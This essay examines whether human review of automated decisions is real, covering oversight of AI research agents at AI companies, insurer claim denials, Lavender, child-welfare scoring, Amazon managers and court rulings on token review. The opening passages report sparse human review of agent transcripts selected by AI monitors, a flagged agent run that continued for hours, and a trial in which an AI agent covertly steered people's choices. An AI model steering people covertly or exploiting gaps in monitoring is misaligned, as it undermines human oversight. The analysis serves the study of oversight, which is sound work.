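AI companies increasingly use AI agents to do their own research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, estimates how much of this work people review, based on figures the companies chose to publish.

At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week on the company's most-used internal platform, or one or two in every thousand. After more automated filtering and summarising, people review about 50, which is one in every 2,000 flagged transcripts and between one in a million and one in two million of all transcripts. OpenAI's figures imply that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its internal coding agents' task records went to a person.

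A low percentage does not by itself show that review is inadequate. If people spent one minute on each of 50 million transcripts a week, Anthropic would need more than 20,000 full-time reviewers. Tax inspectors and auditors also work from samples. But here AI systems choose the sample and write the summaries, so they determine which cases reviewers see and much of what reviewers learn about each one.

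Most of these reviewers are "on the loop," in Baum and Laux's terms, because they review work an agent has already done. Anthropic says that reviews almost always happen within a week. Even a reviewer who starts quickly may be unable to prevent much. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

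People have kept more control over large decisions. Pistillo and colleagues find that senior staff and safety committees still make the consequential go/no-go decisions, such as whether to approve an expensive training run, deploy a new model or weaken the oversight of agents. They also find that people still set the broad direction of research. Anthropic has said it is considering requiring people to approve "certain decisions", but has not said which ones.

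By August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "led" work when it did most of a task from a general request while people supervised, corrected and approved the result. More employees are therefore approving work they once did themselves. One company has reported that its teams may accept code changes "they don't fully understand".

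Approvers also come under more pressure as the rest of the work speeds up. If a project takes ten days of work and one day to approve, approval takes 9% of the total time. If agents cut the work to one day, approval takes half. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. An approver who takes an afternoon to think may be holding up many agents, and may feel she should hurry even if her manager never says so.

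### Flawed proposals as a test of senior approvers

Pistillo and colleagues want companies to test whether the people who authorise large decisions form their own judgment. In this seeded-error test, a company would slip deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents in among the real ones and report how often executives overrode them.

Other industries test reviewers with cases whose correct answers are already known. The US Transportation Security Administration adds fake images of weapons to airport screeners' live X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories must process samples without being told the results, which the regulator knows. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind for people who review AI agents' work. OpenAI has listed reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

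Approvers would take such a test with their usual deadlines and bosses. But airport screeners see thousands of bags, while a company may make only a few major deployment decisions a year. If its executives stopped four of five flawed proposals, the true share they would stop could plausibly be from 28% to 99%. A convincing fake proposal would also need weeks of false test results, and executives would probably hear that something was odd.

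The company would also need to include sound proposals as a control. Even then, a low score could mean that an executive missed the flaw, or that she saw it and did not want to delay a launch.

Pistillo and colleagues cite a recent trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was covertly favoring. Judging how much the agent influenced them requires knowing how often they would have chosen the same option without it.

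### Seconds per case

The time an approver spends on a case is one of the few things in a log that can show that a review wasn't careful. ProPublica calculated that doctors at Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case, which is too little time to read a medical file.

Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure to diagnosis") lists tests and the diagnoses that justify them. Cigna pays claims that match the list and sends the rest to a company doctor for denial. Former employees told ProPublica that doctors signed these denials in batches, and one said that signing 50 took about ten seconds. Doctors also received a monthly scorecard of how many they had handled. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, which would have taken her about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each.

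An average can hide a lot of variation. If Cigna's doctors spent five minutes each on 1,000 of the 300,000 claims and a fifth of a second each on the rest, the average would still be 1.2 seconds. The log would contain 1,000 plausible reviews and 299,000 claims that nobody had considered.

Cigna replied that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx, that the system covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that patients have already had the treatment. It also said that PxDx simply matches codes and doesn't use AI. But the 94% figure doesn't show what the doctors did with the other 6%. And if a doctor signs whatever a system produces, the question of who decides is the same whether the system is a simple list or an AI model.

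In *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a filing in a lawsuit by patients, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says that doctors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information, and that they can work efficiently because the policies rest on scientific evidence. This is a reasonable defence of the policies. If a test is never justified without a certain diagnosis, a doctor may not need long to see that the diagnosis is missing. But it also implies that the people who wrote the list had made most of the decision before the doctor saw the claim.

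ProPublica reported that in 2014 Cigna was paying for a nerve test without reviewing the claims. Cigna's staff estimated that adding the test to the list would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and Cigna added it. A doctor's name would appear on each denial, but the executives who changed the list had far more influence over the number of denials than any one doctor.

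Israel's army reportedly used equally brief checks when deciding whom to kill. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, citing interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the officers, the army allowed wide use of the system after checking a sample and finding it about 90% accurate. Officers then often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

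The armed groups had few if any women in their ranks, so a female target was probably a mistake. The check could catch that kind of mistake, but it could not show that a man was a civilian. If the 90% figure held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 were wrongly marked, and the check would have caught only the women among them. One officer said that he had added nothing except a stamp of approval.

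The army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers are anonymous and the army's logs are not public, so outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute. A log of the time spent on each target would help, because an independent examination of a person's intelligence file takes much longer than 20 seconds.

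Long reviews are harder to interpret. A reviewer may spend ten minutes on a file because she is studying it, the software is slow or she has left her desk. Reviewer A might spend longer than C on some files because she has to decide whether each mistake is worth a bad mark.

### Reversals on appeal

Appeals add a second opinion, which approval logs usually lack. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed when Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he was deficient. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor ruled that it had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

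Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. In a letter to the company, reported by ProPublica, the congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers cited a reversal rate of about 80% for a different group of denials, Cigna's refusals to authorise treatment in advance. She suggested that if PxDx denials were similar, patients were paying for care that their insurance should have covered.

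If both figures applied to the 300,000 denials, patients would appeal 15,000 of them and win 12,000 of those appeals. Nobody would re-examine the other 285,000 denials. The share of wrong denials could be as low as 4%, if only the successful appellants had good claims, or as high as 99%, if everyone who did not appeal did too. People probably appeal more often when they have a strong case, so the true figure is likely to be well below 80%, but the appeals alone are not enough to determine how far below.

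A reversal does not always mean that the first decision was careless. Cigna says its doctors would overturn a denial if a patient or physician supplied new information, and a physician can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. Appeals also miss wrongful approvals, because claimants do not appeal when an insurer pays them by mistake. A reviewer who wrongly approved every payment would therefore have no decisions reversed. Some decisions cannot be reversed at all, such as an air strike that has killed people, whatever their families later show.

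The court in the lawsuit against Cigna has not yet ruled on whether the doctors' sign-off was adequate. In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed the patients' main claim for benefits but let them continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to them and competed unfairly. According to *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. Under the timetable the two sides proposed, arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action would last until March 2027.

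### NaviHealth's targets

A log that records only the final signature can leave out the people who were under pressure to follow the system. At NaviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that used the nH Predict algorithm, a doctor signed each denial of further nursing-home care. Earlier in the process, other staff had to stay within 3%, and later 1%, of the algorithm's predictions.

Ross and Herman (2023), the STAT reporters who uncovered the targets, explain that the company added up the days for all of a case manager's patients. Under the 1% target, ten patients with a combined prediction of 100 days could stay 101 days in total. One case manager had 27 patients. If the algorithm had predicted 17 days for each, the 3% target would have allowed about 14 extra days in total, and the 1% target fewer than five. Under the 1% target, a single patient who needed another week would have put her over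 the limit unless others left early.

Former case managers said they risked discipline or dismissal if they missed the target. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said NaviHealth fired her for missing goals, including this one, and for filing documents late. She blamed the late filing on her caseload. UnitedHealth replied that it did not judge staff on this measure alone and did not apply the target to individual patients.

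According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators can approve further care but cannot deny it. A coordinator who cannot establish that care is medically necessary refers the case to one of about 122 doctors, who applies Medicare's criteria without relying on the nH Predict algorithm. The company says coordinators use the algorithm to plan for patients' discharge and to help choose when to review a case.

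Even if all of this is true, the algorithm could still have shaped the outcome. It influenced when a coordinator looked at a patient's case, and the target gave her a reason to refer the case to a doctor instead of approving more days. The doctor might never have seen the prediction. A coordinator in this position resembles Reviewer A.

The doctors' override rate could also mislead an auditor. Case managers told Ross and Herman that doctors rejected most of their requests for longer stays. In a log, a doctor who often overrules her colleagues looks independent. But by the staff's account, these reversals brought decisions back into line with the algorithm. A supervisor even told employees that one doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". (A senior manager told the reporters that NaviHealth trains doctors to read all the documents and was unaware of the complaint.)

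The patients' lawsuit depends on a similar question. A judge dismissed most of their claims in February 2025, but let them argue that UnitedHealth broke its contractual promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. UnitedHealth then objected to handing over several kinds of document, including records of employees' pay and discipline. Becker's reports in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* that a magistrate judge granted the patients' requests in six of seven categories in March 2026, some only in part. *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that the two sides were still arguing in August about whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence.

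Pay and disciplinary records matter more here than the approval log. They could show whether coordinators who approved longer stays were paid less or disciplined more often, even when Medicare's rules supported their decisions.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff overrode bad recommendations without anyone asking them to. They answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which ones the county should investigate. A tool gives each case a risk score from 1 to 20, based on county records. For a time, a technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores.

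De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated what the correct scores would have been. Staff had paid attention to the tool, and their decisions changed after the county introduced it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even for the highest scores, where they needed a supervisor's permission not to investigate.

The fault was in effect an accidental seeded-error test. Staff didn't know that anyone would study their decisions, so they had no reason to take extra care. The researchers could also compare the wrong scores with correct ones, which isn't possible with Cigna's spreadsheets or Claude Code's approval rate. But a correct score is only a better estimate of risk and doesn't show whether a particular child was in danger. Staff also missed some of the errors.

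The hotline staff could notice when a score did not fit the case because they had access to information that many approvers lack. They had heard the caller's allegations, which the tool did not use, and could look up much of a family's history themselves. According to former employees, Cigna's doctors had a list of mismatched codes but no patient file.

Information is not the whole explanation, because NaviHealth's case managers had plenty of it. They were licensed clinicians who spoke to patients and read their notes, and they often thought the algorithm was wrong. But every extra day counted against their target. Allegheny's staff had to ask a supervisor to depart from the highest scores, which took effort, but a supervisor who agreed would share responsibility for the decision. These workplaces differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot prove that the target made the difference,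 but it suggests that giving approvers better information will achieve little if the deployer penalises them for using it.

### Reasons for agreeing

None of these records directly shows why an approver agreed. Appeals might eventually distinguish Reviewer C from A and B, who let through more wrongful refusals. But if A lets through 30 a month and only 5% of those claimants appeal, she would face one or two justified appeals a month. The insurer might then need a year of data to tell whether she lets through more wrongful refusals than C or whether more of hers were appealed by chance.

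The dates of approvals can be more informative than the totals. NaviHealth tightened its target from 3% to 1% between 2022 and 2023. If case managers then began to request fewer extra days for patients who were just as ill, the new target would be the likely cause. A single series of monthly figures would not be enough to identify the cause. One internal presentation from 2023 showed a group of case managers meeting the 1% target early in the year and exceeding it by the summer. They may have started to resist, or their patients may have been sicker.

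An auditor could look for similar changes in the insurer's log. If A's overrides rose sharply while her manager was on leave, that would suggest she had been under pressure. But the log would not show how B lost confidence in her own reading of a file.

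## What approvers and supervisors report

An interviewer can ask an approver why she agreed with a system, which logs seldom show. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, the behavioral scientist Hallsworth argues that people who plan oversight think too little about what it feels like to do it. Some of the most detailed accounts come from supervisors who apply a system's forecasts and scores to other people. Like the claims reviewer, they have to decide whether to follow the system, though they do not sign off on each recommendation.

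### Amazon's middle managers in Poland

*The Algorithm’s Middlemen* draws on interviews with 26 middle managers at Amazon's Polish warehouses, 14 interviewed in 2018–2019 and 12 in 2023–2025. They ranged from new area managers to operations managers who ran whole shifts. Amazon's software assigns tasks, tracks each worker's speed and predicts how much work will arrive. Managers are supposed to plan leave and overtime around these predictions.

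Almost all of them privately doubted the predictions. One said the error rate could reach 40 or 50%. Another had noticed that Germans order more when it rains for weeks in summer, and could not understand how a whole team of analysts in Seattle had missed this.

Few argued with their superiors about it, and some kept their own spreadsheets. One described adjusting leave and overtime within the team without telling senior managers, then explaining any departure from the plan with "a good, cohesive narrative".

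The managers had reasons for keeping quiet. One asked two or three questions at the end of an international meeting and was reprimanded the next day for making the warehouse look bad. Another had often sided with employees against the human resources department, lost its support, and so had no warning when someone tried to set a trap. A third had learned to stay silent in meetings because objecting only brought stress and enemies.

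The manager who received the reprimand added that French and British colleagues on the same calls could say openly that a plan was impossible. If that is right, the software alone does not explain why Polish managers stayed silent. *The Algorithm's Middlemen* points to Poland's weak unions and to Amazon's use of Polish warehouses as a cheap alternative to German ones. Jobs were also insecure. One area manager was the only person left from a team of about ten.

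These managers had to act as though they accepted the forecasts, but some of them still decided how many people would work. They seem to have kept this discretion only as long as nobody above them had to admit that a forecast was wrong. Their position was almost the opposite of that of an approver whose authority is only formal.

Secret overrides can mislead anyone who relies on logs. Suppose the claims system recommends refusing a valid claim because a doctor has worded the diagnosis badly. Reviewer A could approve the refusal, phone the doctor and ask for a new claim with clearer wording. The system would then recommend payment, and she would approve that too. The log would show two agreements and no override, although the claimant got his money only because A phoned the doctor.

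Such corrections also make a system look more reliable than it is. If a manager quietly calls in extra staff after a low forecast and every parcel leaves on time, headquarters thinks the plan worked. It may then see even less reason to let managers depart from the next plan.

### The same company seen by its workers

Cheon and Erickson (2025), in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, studied Amazon's warehouses from the workers' side. Over two years they observed workers' online communities and interviewed 16 workers. The company tracks labor through handheld devices and barcodes on products and badges, but its records can differ from the work someone has done, and a person then has to sort out the difference. Cheon and Erickson find that managers keep the power to interpret and change the metrics.

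Suppose a worker normally handles 100 items an hour, and her scanner fails for 30 minutes of a ten-hour shift. Her recorded rate falls to 95, although she worked at her usual speed the rest of the time. Her manager can correct the record or let it stand, and that choice might determine whether she gets a warning. But he probably had no say in the rate the company expects.

The two studies seem to disagree about how much discretion managers have. This may be because workers encounter a manager's power when he judges their records, while managers run into its limits when they deal with their own superiors. A claimant and a claims reviewer could likewise give different but honest accounts of the reviewer's power.

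The Polish managers also described using this power to protect workers. One would accept a broken computer as an explanation for a poor result, and others quoted Amazon's "Leadership Principles" to defend someone against a bad evaluation. But one said the extra work and explaining made this approach impossible to keep up for long.

Cheon and Erickson also discuss relief from boredom as a motive, separate from fear. The sociologist Michael Burawoy worked in a factory where employees made a game of beating their production quotas. Neither coercion nor the extra pay explained how hard they played. Winning made the work less boring, and it also gave the company more output.

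A claims reviewer could get caught up in her hourly total in the same way. She would approve files quickly because she enjoyed a good score, and she might truthfully tell an interviewer that nobody had pressured her. By Christman's test, her autonomy would depend on how she felt about this motive once she understood how she came to have it, but the claims would get little review either way.

### The OECD's employer survey

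Interviews with a few dozen people cannot show how common any of this is. *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports a much larger survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Between June and August 2024, interviewers spoke by telephone with 6,047 mid-level managers at firms with at least 20 employees in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States.

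The survey covered 15 uses of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, from setting schedules to punishing poor performance. About 90% of American firms had at least one such tool, compared with 79% of firms in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. Many of these tools do not use AI.

Of the managers who used the tools, 60% said their decisions had improved. They credited better information, greater speed and more autonomy. But nearly two-thirds had at least one concern. The most common, at 28%, was unclear accountability for wrong decisions, while 27% said they could not follow the software's logic and 27% saw inadequate protection of workers' health.

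If the figures for better decisions and for concerns cover the same managers, at least 24% reported both. Managers can find a tool useful on most days without knowing who would be held responsible for its mistakes. That uncertainty might even lead them to follow it more often, since a bad decision is usually easier to defend when the software recommended it than when they went against its advice.

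The managers' reports of greater autonomy are hard to reconcile with the interviews in Poland. One explanation is that the OECD asked about a broad range of tools, including scheduling software that managers may be free to ignore. Another is that the tools in the survey direct and monitor workers, so they may well give managers more control over their staff. Amazon's managers in Poland used such tools too, but their own superiors also judged them by the results.

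The survey's list of possible problems covered bias, explanations, accountability, health, and whether workers knew about the software. The list did not include what happens to managers who go against the software's recommendations, so the survey provides little evidence about whether managers were free to disagree.

### Doctors, engineers and claims staff

Professionals may worry about their standing as well as their jobs. For *AI in the Workplace*, Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026) interviewed 24 people in early 2024. Eight worked in IT, eight in restaurants and similar services, and eight in healthcare, nearly all of them as doctors. Participants described their current work and then imagined doing it with an AI of their choice.

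The IT and healthcare staff expected to lose social standing because others would wrongly assume the AI did most of their work. The service staff expected to gain standing from working with AI. These are mostly predictions rather than experience. All the IT staff already used language models at work, but only one healthcare participant regularly used AI tools, and he used them for research.

A doctor with this worry might override a system in front of a patient to show that she was still in charge. Reviewer A's fear makes her less likely to override. Concern for standing can therefore lead to too many overrides or too few, depending on whose opinion the approver cares about.

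Claims staff have spoken mainly to journalists and lawyers. IMD's *The looming AI risk*, an article from a Swiss business school, repeats a former Cigna doctor's remark to ProPublica: "We literally click and submit." The remark doesn't explain why the doctors did this. They may have had too little time or information, or believed the list of mismatched codes was right. NaviHealth's former case managers did give a reason, the risk of being fired.

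### Five reasons for agreeing

People's accounts suggest several reasons for following a system, and different theories help to explain each one.

| Reason | Example or evidence | Theory it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of consequences | A manager received a reprimand for asking questions | Duress, which asks what happens to someone who refuses. Coercive control also matters if the fear built up over many incidents |
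| Lack of time | A manager could not keep up the extra work of making exceptions | Coercive control, which includes denying someone the means to resist, and Oshana's account of actual power |
| Lack of information | 27% of managers in the OECD survey could not follow the software's logic | Relational autonomy, especially competence in a particular area of skill |
| Lack of confidence | Reviewer B assumes that she has missed something | Relational autonomy, especially self-trust and readiness to answer |
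| Honest agreement | 60% of managers in the same survey said their decisions had improved | Relational autonomy, if the agreement depends on good reasons. There is nothing for duress to explain |

Fear and lack of time can be hard to separate. If an override takes six minutes and a manager counts files per hour, a reviewer who says she has no time may mean that she fears a bad score. An interviewer could ask what she would do if she had twice as long for each file but the same hourly target. If she would still let mistakes pass, she was probably not short of time.

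Approvers **lack information** of different kinds. The Polish managers knew a lot about local conditions but little about how the forecasts worked. In *Between control and participation*, a logistics case study, Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling (2024) found that algorithmic management centralised knowledge and left workers with less power, although surveillance was not its aim. AI agents may worsen the problem. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) point out that agents act fast and across many systems, so a small mistake can spread. The person approving the result may see only the last step.

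**Lack of confidence** is the reason approvers are least likely to report. The Polish managers had plenty of confidence in their own judgment. If asked why they agreed so often, Reviewers B and C would probably both answer that the system is usually right. A survey that took their answers at face value would count both as honest agreement, and some of the OECD's 60% may be more like B than C.

An interviewer might learn more by asking each reviewer to describe the last time the file and the summary seemed to conflict, and what she did next. C would explain how she resolved the conflict. B might say that she read the summary again until it made sense. If A trusted the interviewer enough, she might say that she knew the summary was wrong.

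The 34 call-centre workers Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe studied in the UK and Greece traced their concerns to business models and managers as well as to the software. This fits the Polish manager's account of the European calls, and it suggests that an investigator who asks only about the AI system will miss some of the reasons people follow it.

### How far to trust the answers

The interview studies are small and rely on volunteers. The Polish researchers found managers through informal networks, which may have attracted the most frustrated ones. They looked for cases that did not fit their findings and checked managers' accounts against company documents, but these steps could not make the sample representative. They also noted that fear of reprisals may have affected who agreed to talk and how frankly they spoke.

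People can also misjudge their own influence. A manager may remember the rainy weeks when he beat the forecast and forget the weeks when he did worse. A researcher could check this by comparing a year of predictions from the managers' private spreadsheets with the official forecasts and the orders that arrived. If the managers were usually closer, their overrides were useful; otherwise, they influenced the plans but made them worse.

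Some people have reasons to understate their influence. A reviewer facing a complaint may prefer to say that the system decided, while her employer may prefer to say that she did. Each might say the opposite if the same decision turned out well.

Employer surveys are also limited because managers answer for their staff. In the OECD survey, about 63% of firms reported consulting workers or their representatives. But TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, objects in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025) that these firms mainly consulted managers. Both TUAC and the managers who answered the survey have an interest in the question.

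Employees in the Nordic countries have been less positive. A policy study from the think tank FEPS describes a Finnish survey in which fewer than half of respondents were satisfied with their employer's communication or felt able to influence decisions about algorithms. In a Norwegian survey, workers associated algorithmic management with less autonomy, heavier workloads and more stress, though much depended on workplace conditions. Neither country was in the OECD survey, so national differences may partly explain the less positive results.

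Researchers can use a list experiment to ask about things people are afraid to admit. They could give half of a large group of reviewers four harmless statements, and give the other half the same four plus "I have approved a refusal I thought was wrong because I feared the consequences of overriding it." Each reviewer would report only how many statements were true of her. If the averages were 1.8 and 2.1, about 30% of the reviewers would have done it, and in most cases nobody could tell which ones. Even with 500 reviewers in each half, the estimate could easily be wrong by ten percentage points, so the method would suit an industry-wide survey better than a single office.

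## Court rulings and regulators' findings on token review

Someone who loses a job, a loan or an insurance payment can rarely question the person who signed the decision, but may still be able to persuade a court that somebody else made it, or that nobody did. Judges were asking who had really made a decision, and not just who had signed it, long before AI, often because a fair-minded manager had relied on what a biased colleague said.

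### The cat's paw

American lawyers speak of a *cat's paw* case when a biased supervisor who cannot dismiss an employee gets an unbiased superior to do it. The term comes from a fable in which a monkey flatters a cat into pulling chestnuts out of a fire, and the cat burns its paws and gets nothing. The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011).

Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and an army reservist. His supervisor, Janice Mulally, asked a colleague to help her "get rid of him", and her boss, Michael Korenchuk, called his military duties a waste of taxpayers' money. Mulally gave Staub a disciplinary warning for breaking a rule that, according to him, did not exist. The warning ordered him to report to Mulally or Korenchuk whenever he had no patients. Three months later, Korenchuk told Linda Buck, the head of human resources, that Staub had left his desk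 without informing a supervisor. Staub said he had left a voicemail. Buck read his personnel file and fired him. Staub complained that Mulally had invented the accusation behind the warning, but Buck stood by her decision without asking Mulally about it.

Nobody claimed that Buck was biased. A jury awarded Staub $57,640, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because Buck had not relied entirely on the two supervisors. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling and left the lower court to decide whether Staub needed a new trial. Under its test, the employer is liable if three things are true:

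- A supervisor did something out of hostility to the employee's military service.
- The supervisor intended it to lead to a dismissal or other penalty.
- It was a *proximate cause* of the penalty, which means that the link between them was reasonably direct.

Buck's use of her own judgment did not break the causal link, because an injury can have several proximate causes. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, worried that an employer could otherwise keep a personnel official away from the supervisors, have her read the file before each dismissal, and so escape liability for whatever the supervisors had put in it. A deployer that places a reviewer at the end of an automated process may hope for similar protection.

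The hospital argued that at least an independent investigation should protect an employer from liability, but the majority refused to make this a fixed rule. An employer is not liable if it proves that the investigation led to a dismissal for reasons unrelated to the supervisor's biased act. The biased report may still count as a cause if the investigator considers it without establishing that the dismissal was entirely justified apart from it. If the investigator relies on the biased supervisor for facts, the employer has in effect delegated the fact-finding to that supervisor.

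By analogy, a claims reviewer would break the link only if she found grounds for refusal in the file itself. That is hard to do in 90 seconds, especially after reading the system's summary. If she takes her facts from the summary, the insurer has delegated the fact-finding to the system, even if she thinks carefully about what those facts imply.

Justice Alito agreed that Staub should win, but he would have held employers liable only when they had actually delegated the decision. In his view, an employer delegates the decision if the official merely rubber-stamps a recommendation, and delegates part of it if she has been warned that her information may be tainted and does not investigate. But an official who reasonably investigates the warning and finds nothing wrong has made her own decision. Alito compared her to a judge, who does not delegate the decision in a case to a witness by believing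 the witness's testimony.

His approach would separate the three reviewers fairly well. Reviewers A and B are warned when they notice that a file conflicts with its summary, but only Reviewer C acts on such a warning. The approach would be harder to apply to a reviewer who works too fast to notice any conflict, unless the court was willing to call her work rubber-stamping.

### Systems without a motive

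The *Staub* test requires a person who was hostile to the employee and intended to harm him. An insurer's claims system is not hostile to anyone. A court might find the motive in a person behind the system, such as a manager who lowered the refusal threshold for one neighbourhood because he disliked the people who lived there, and the reviewer would then be his cat's paw. But many biased systems learned their bias from old data, without anyone involved wanting people rejected.

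American employment law has a second route to liability, *disparate impact*, which does not require a discriminatory motive. A practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group and the employer cannot justify it. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), published in the *Stanford Law Review Online*, examines a lawsuit that uses this route against a vendor.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through the software company Workday's screening platform. Employers rejected him every time, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate-impact claims continue. Federal discrimination law covers "any agent" of an employer. She accepted that Workday could be one because its software was allegedly "participating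 in the decisionmaking process" and not just applying the employers' criteria by rote. By contrast, she said, the maker of spreadsheet software would not be the agent of an employer that used it to filter out everyone over forty.

In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide. Workday had disclosed that its platform processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. These rulings concern whether the case can go forward, and no court has yet found that Workday discriminated.

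An agent normally works under someone else's control, but employers cannot see Workday's decision rules, which makes it harder to treat Workday as their agent. Chang argues that employers keep the right to control the vendor even if they seldom use it. They can cancel the contract, switch features off, audit the results or override individual recommendations. Chang uses the term "Functional Control Inversion" for this arrangement, in which the employer keeps these formal powers while the vendor's software does the screening.

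The closest parallel to an approver is a recruiter who reviews candidates recommended by HiredScore, a product that Workday acquired in 2024. Chang argues that the vendor is an agent if the employer's recruiters rubber-stamp the output in practice, but not if they treat it as one input among several. A recommendation that recruiters can override but almost never do should count as much as an automatic rejection. To show rubber-stamping at the start of a lawsuit, an applicant could point to the vendor's advertised savings in screening time, or to statistics showing that nobody below a certain score gets an interview.

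This argument works for a system that has no motive, because the applicant only has to show who did the screening. It works less well for Reviewer C, because a court that relied on override rates would wrongly conclude that the vendor was deciding her cases. Advertised time savings are also weak evidence, because a tool can save time just by finding the right page of a file. A court could learn more from how recruiters handle planted errors, if the employer had tested this.

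In January 2025 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website, and in April President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact claims low priority. Chang argues that Mobley's theory survives these changes because it rests on the wording of the statute and the ordinary law of agency. Chang also finds support in California's October 2025 regulations, which define an employer's agent similarly, and describes Judge Lin, the Californian regulators and Mobley's lawyers as three independent drafters who converged on one idea. This overstates the agreement, because the lawyers were arguing for their client and the regulators finished their text after the judge's order.

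### Deciding under dictation

In public law, when a statute gives a decision to a particular official or body, that official or body must make it and may not simply do what someone else says. This rule applies regardless of motive, and lawyers call a breach of it *acting under dictation*.

In the English case *H Lavender & Son v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to extract gravel from good farmland. The housing minister had the power to allow it, but his policy was to refuse such applications unless the agriculture minister had no objection. The agriculture minister objected, so the housing minister refused the application. The judge quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made a decision that belonged to the housing minister. The company did not need to prove that either minister was biased or dishonest.

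Two older cinema cases look more like an approval workflow. In *Ellis v Dubowski* (1921), a licensing authority had banned cinemas from showing any film that the British Board of Film Censors, a private body, had not certified. The court held that this handed the authority's power to the Board. In *Mills v London County Council* (1925), the court upheld a similar condition because the council could still consent to an uncertified film. The council could follow the Board nearly every time, as long as it kept the power to disagree.

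On this reasoning, a policy of never overriding the tool is a problem, but a low override rate alone is not. The UK Home Office's immigration officials can reject their tool's recommendations, so the arrangement looks formally lawful. An official who accepted every recommendation without reading it would probably be acting under dictation, though a migrant would find this hard to prove.

The rule would be less useful against A's manager, even if she worked for a government department, because officials often exercise powers that legally belong to a minister, and their superiors can normally direct them. It would not apply to a private insurer. Data protection law covers companies as well as public bodies, and it has produced the most detailed rulings on token review.

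### Uber's risk team

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Organisations may make such decisions in some circumstances, for instance with the person's explicit consent, but they must then provide safeguards. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains that, under European regulators' guidelines, organisations cannot avoid the article by adding a human reviewer for show, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

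A group of Uber drivers tested this in the Netherlands, where the company has its European headquarters. Uber had permanently closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud. Its software looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of a risk team had to agree before Uber closed an account. In March 2021 an Amsterdam court held that the closures were not automated decision-making. According to WageIndicator's *UBER BV / Uber drivers (deactivation of drivers' accounts)*, the judge reasoned that the two employees had made the final decision.

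In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the four drivers. Uber said its protocols required the team to consider facts beyond what the software reported. But according to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber did not explain how the employees had influenced these decisions, and the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers* adds that the court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team, based in Kraków, had spoken to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent.

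The court found that the team's review was "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", as translated by Fountain Court Chambers (2023), one of whose barristers had advised the drivers' lawyer. The three decisions were therefore solely automated, and Uber had to explain them. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, which made it plausible that a person had really intervened.

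The two courts examined the same procedure. The first accepted a description of it, while the second wanted to know what the employees had done. The appeal judges found that Uber had not shown that its review was real, but they did not find that the team was incompetent or that its managers had put it under pressure. It seems fair to expect a deployer to show that its review was real, because a driver in London has no access to records in Kraków. Having two reviewers did not help Uber, since a second signature adds little if nobody can say what either reviewer looked at.

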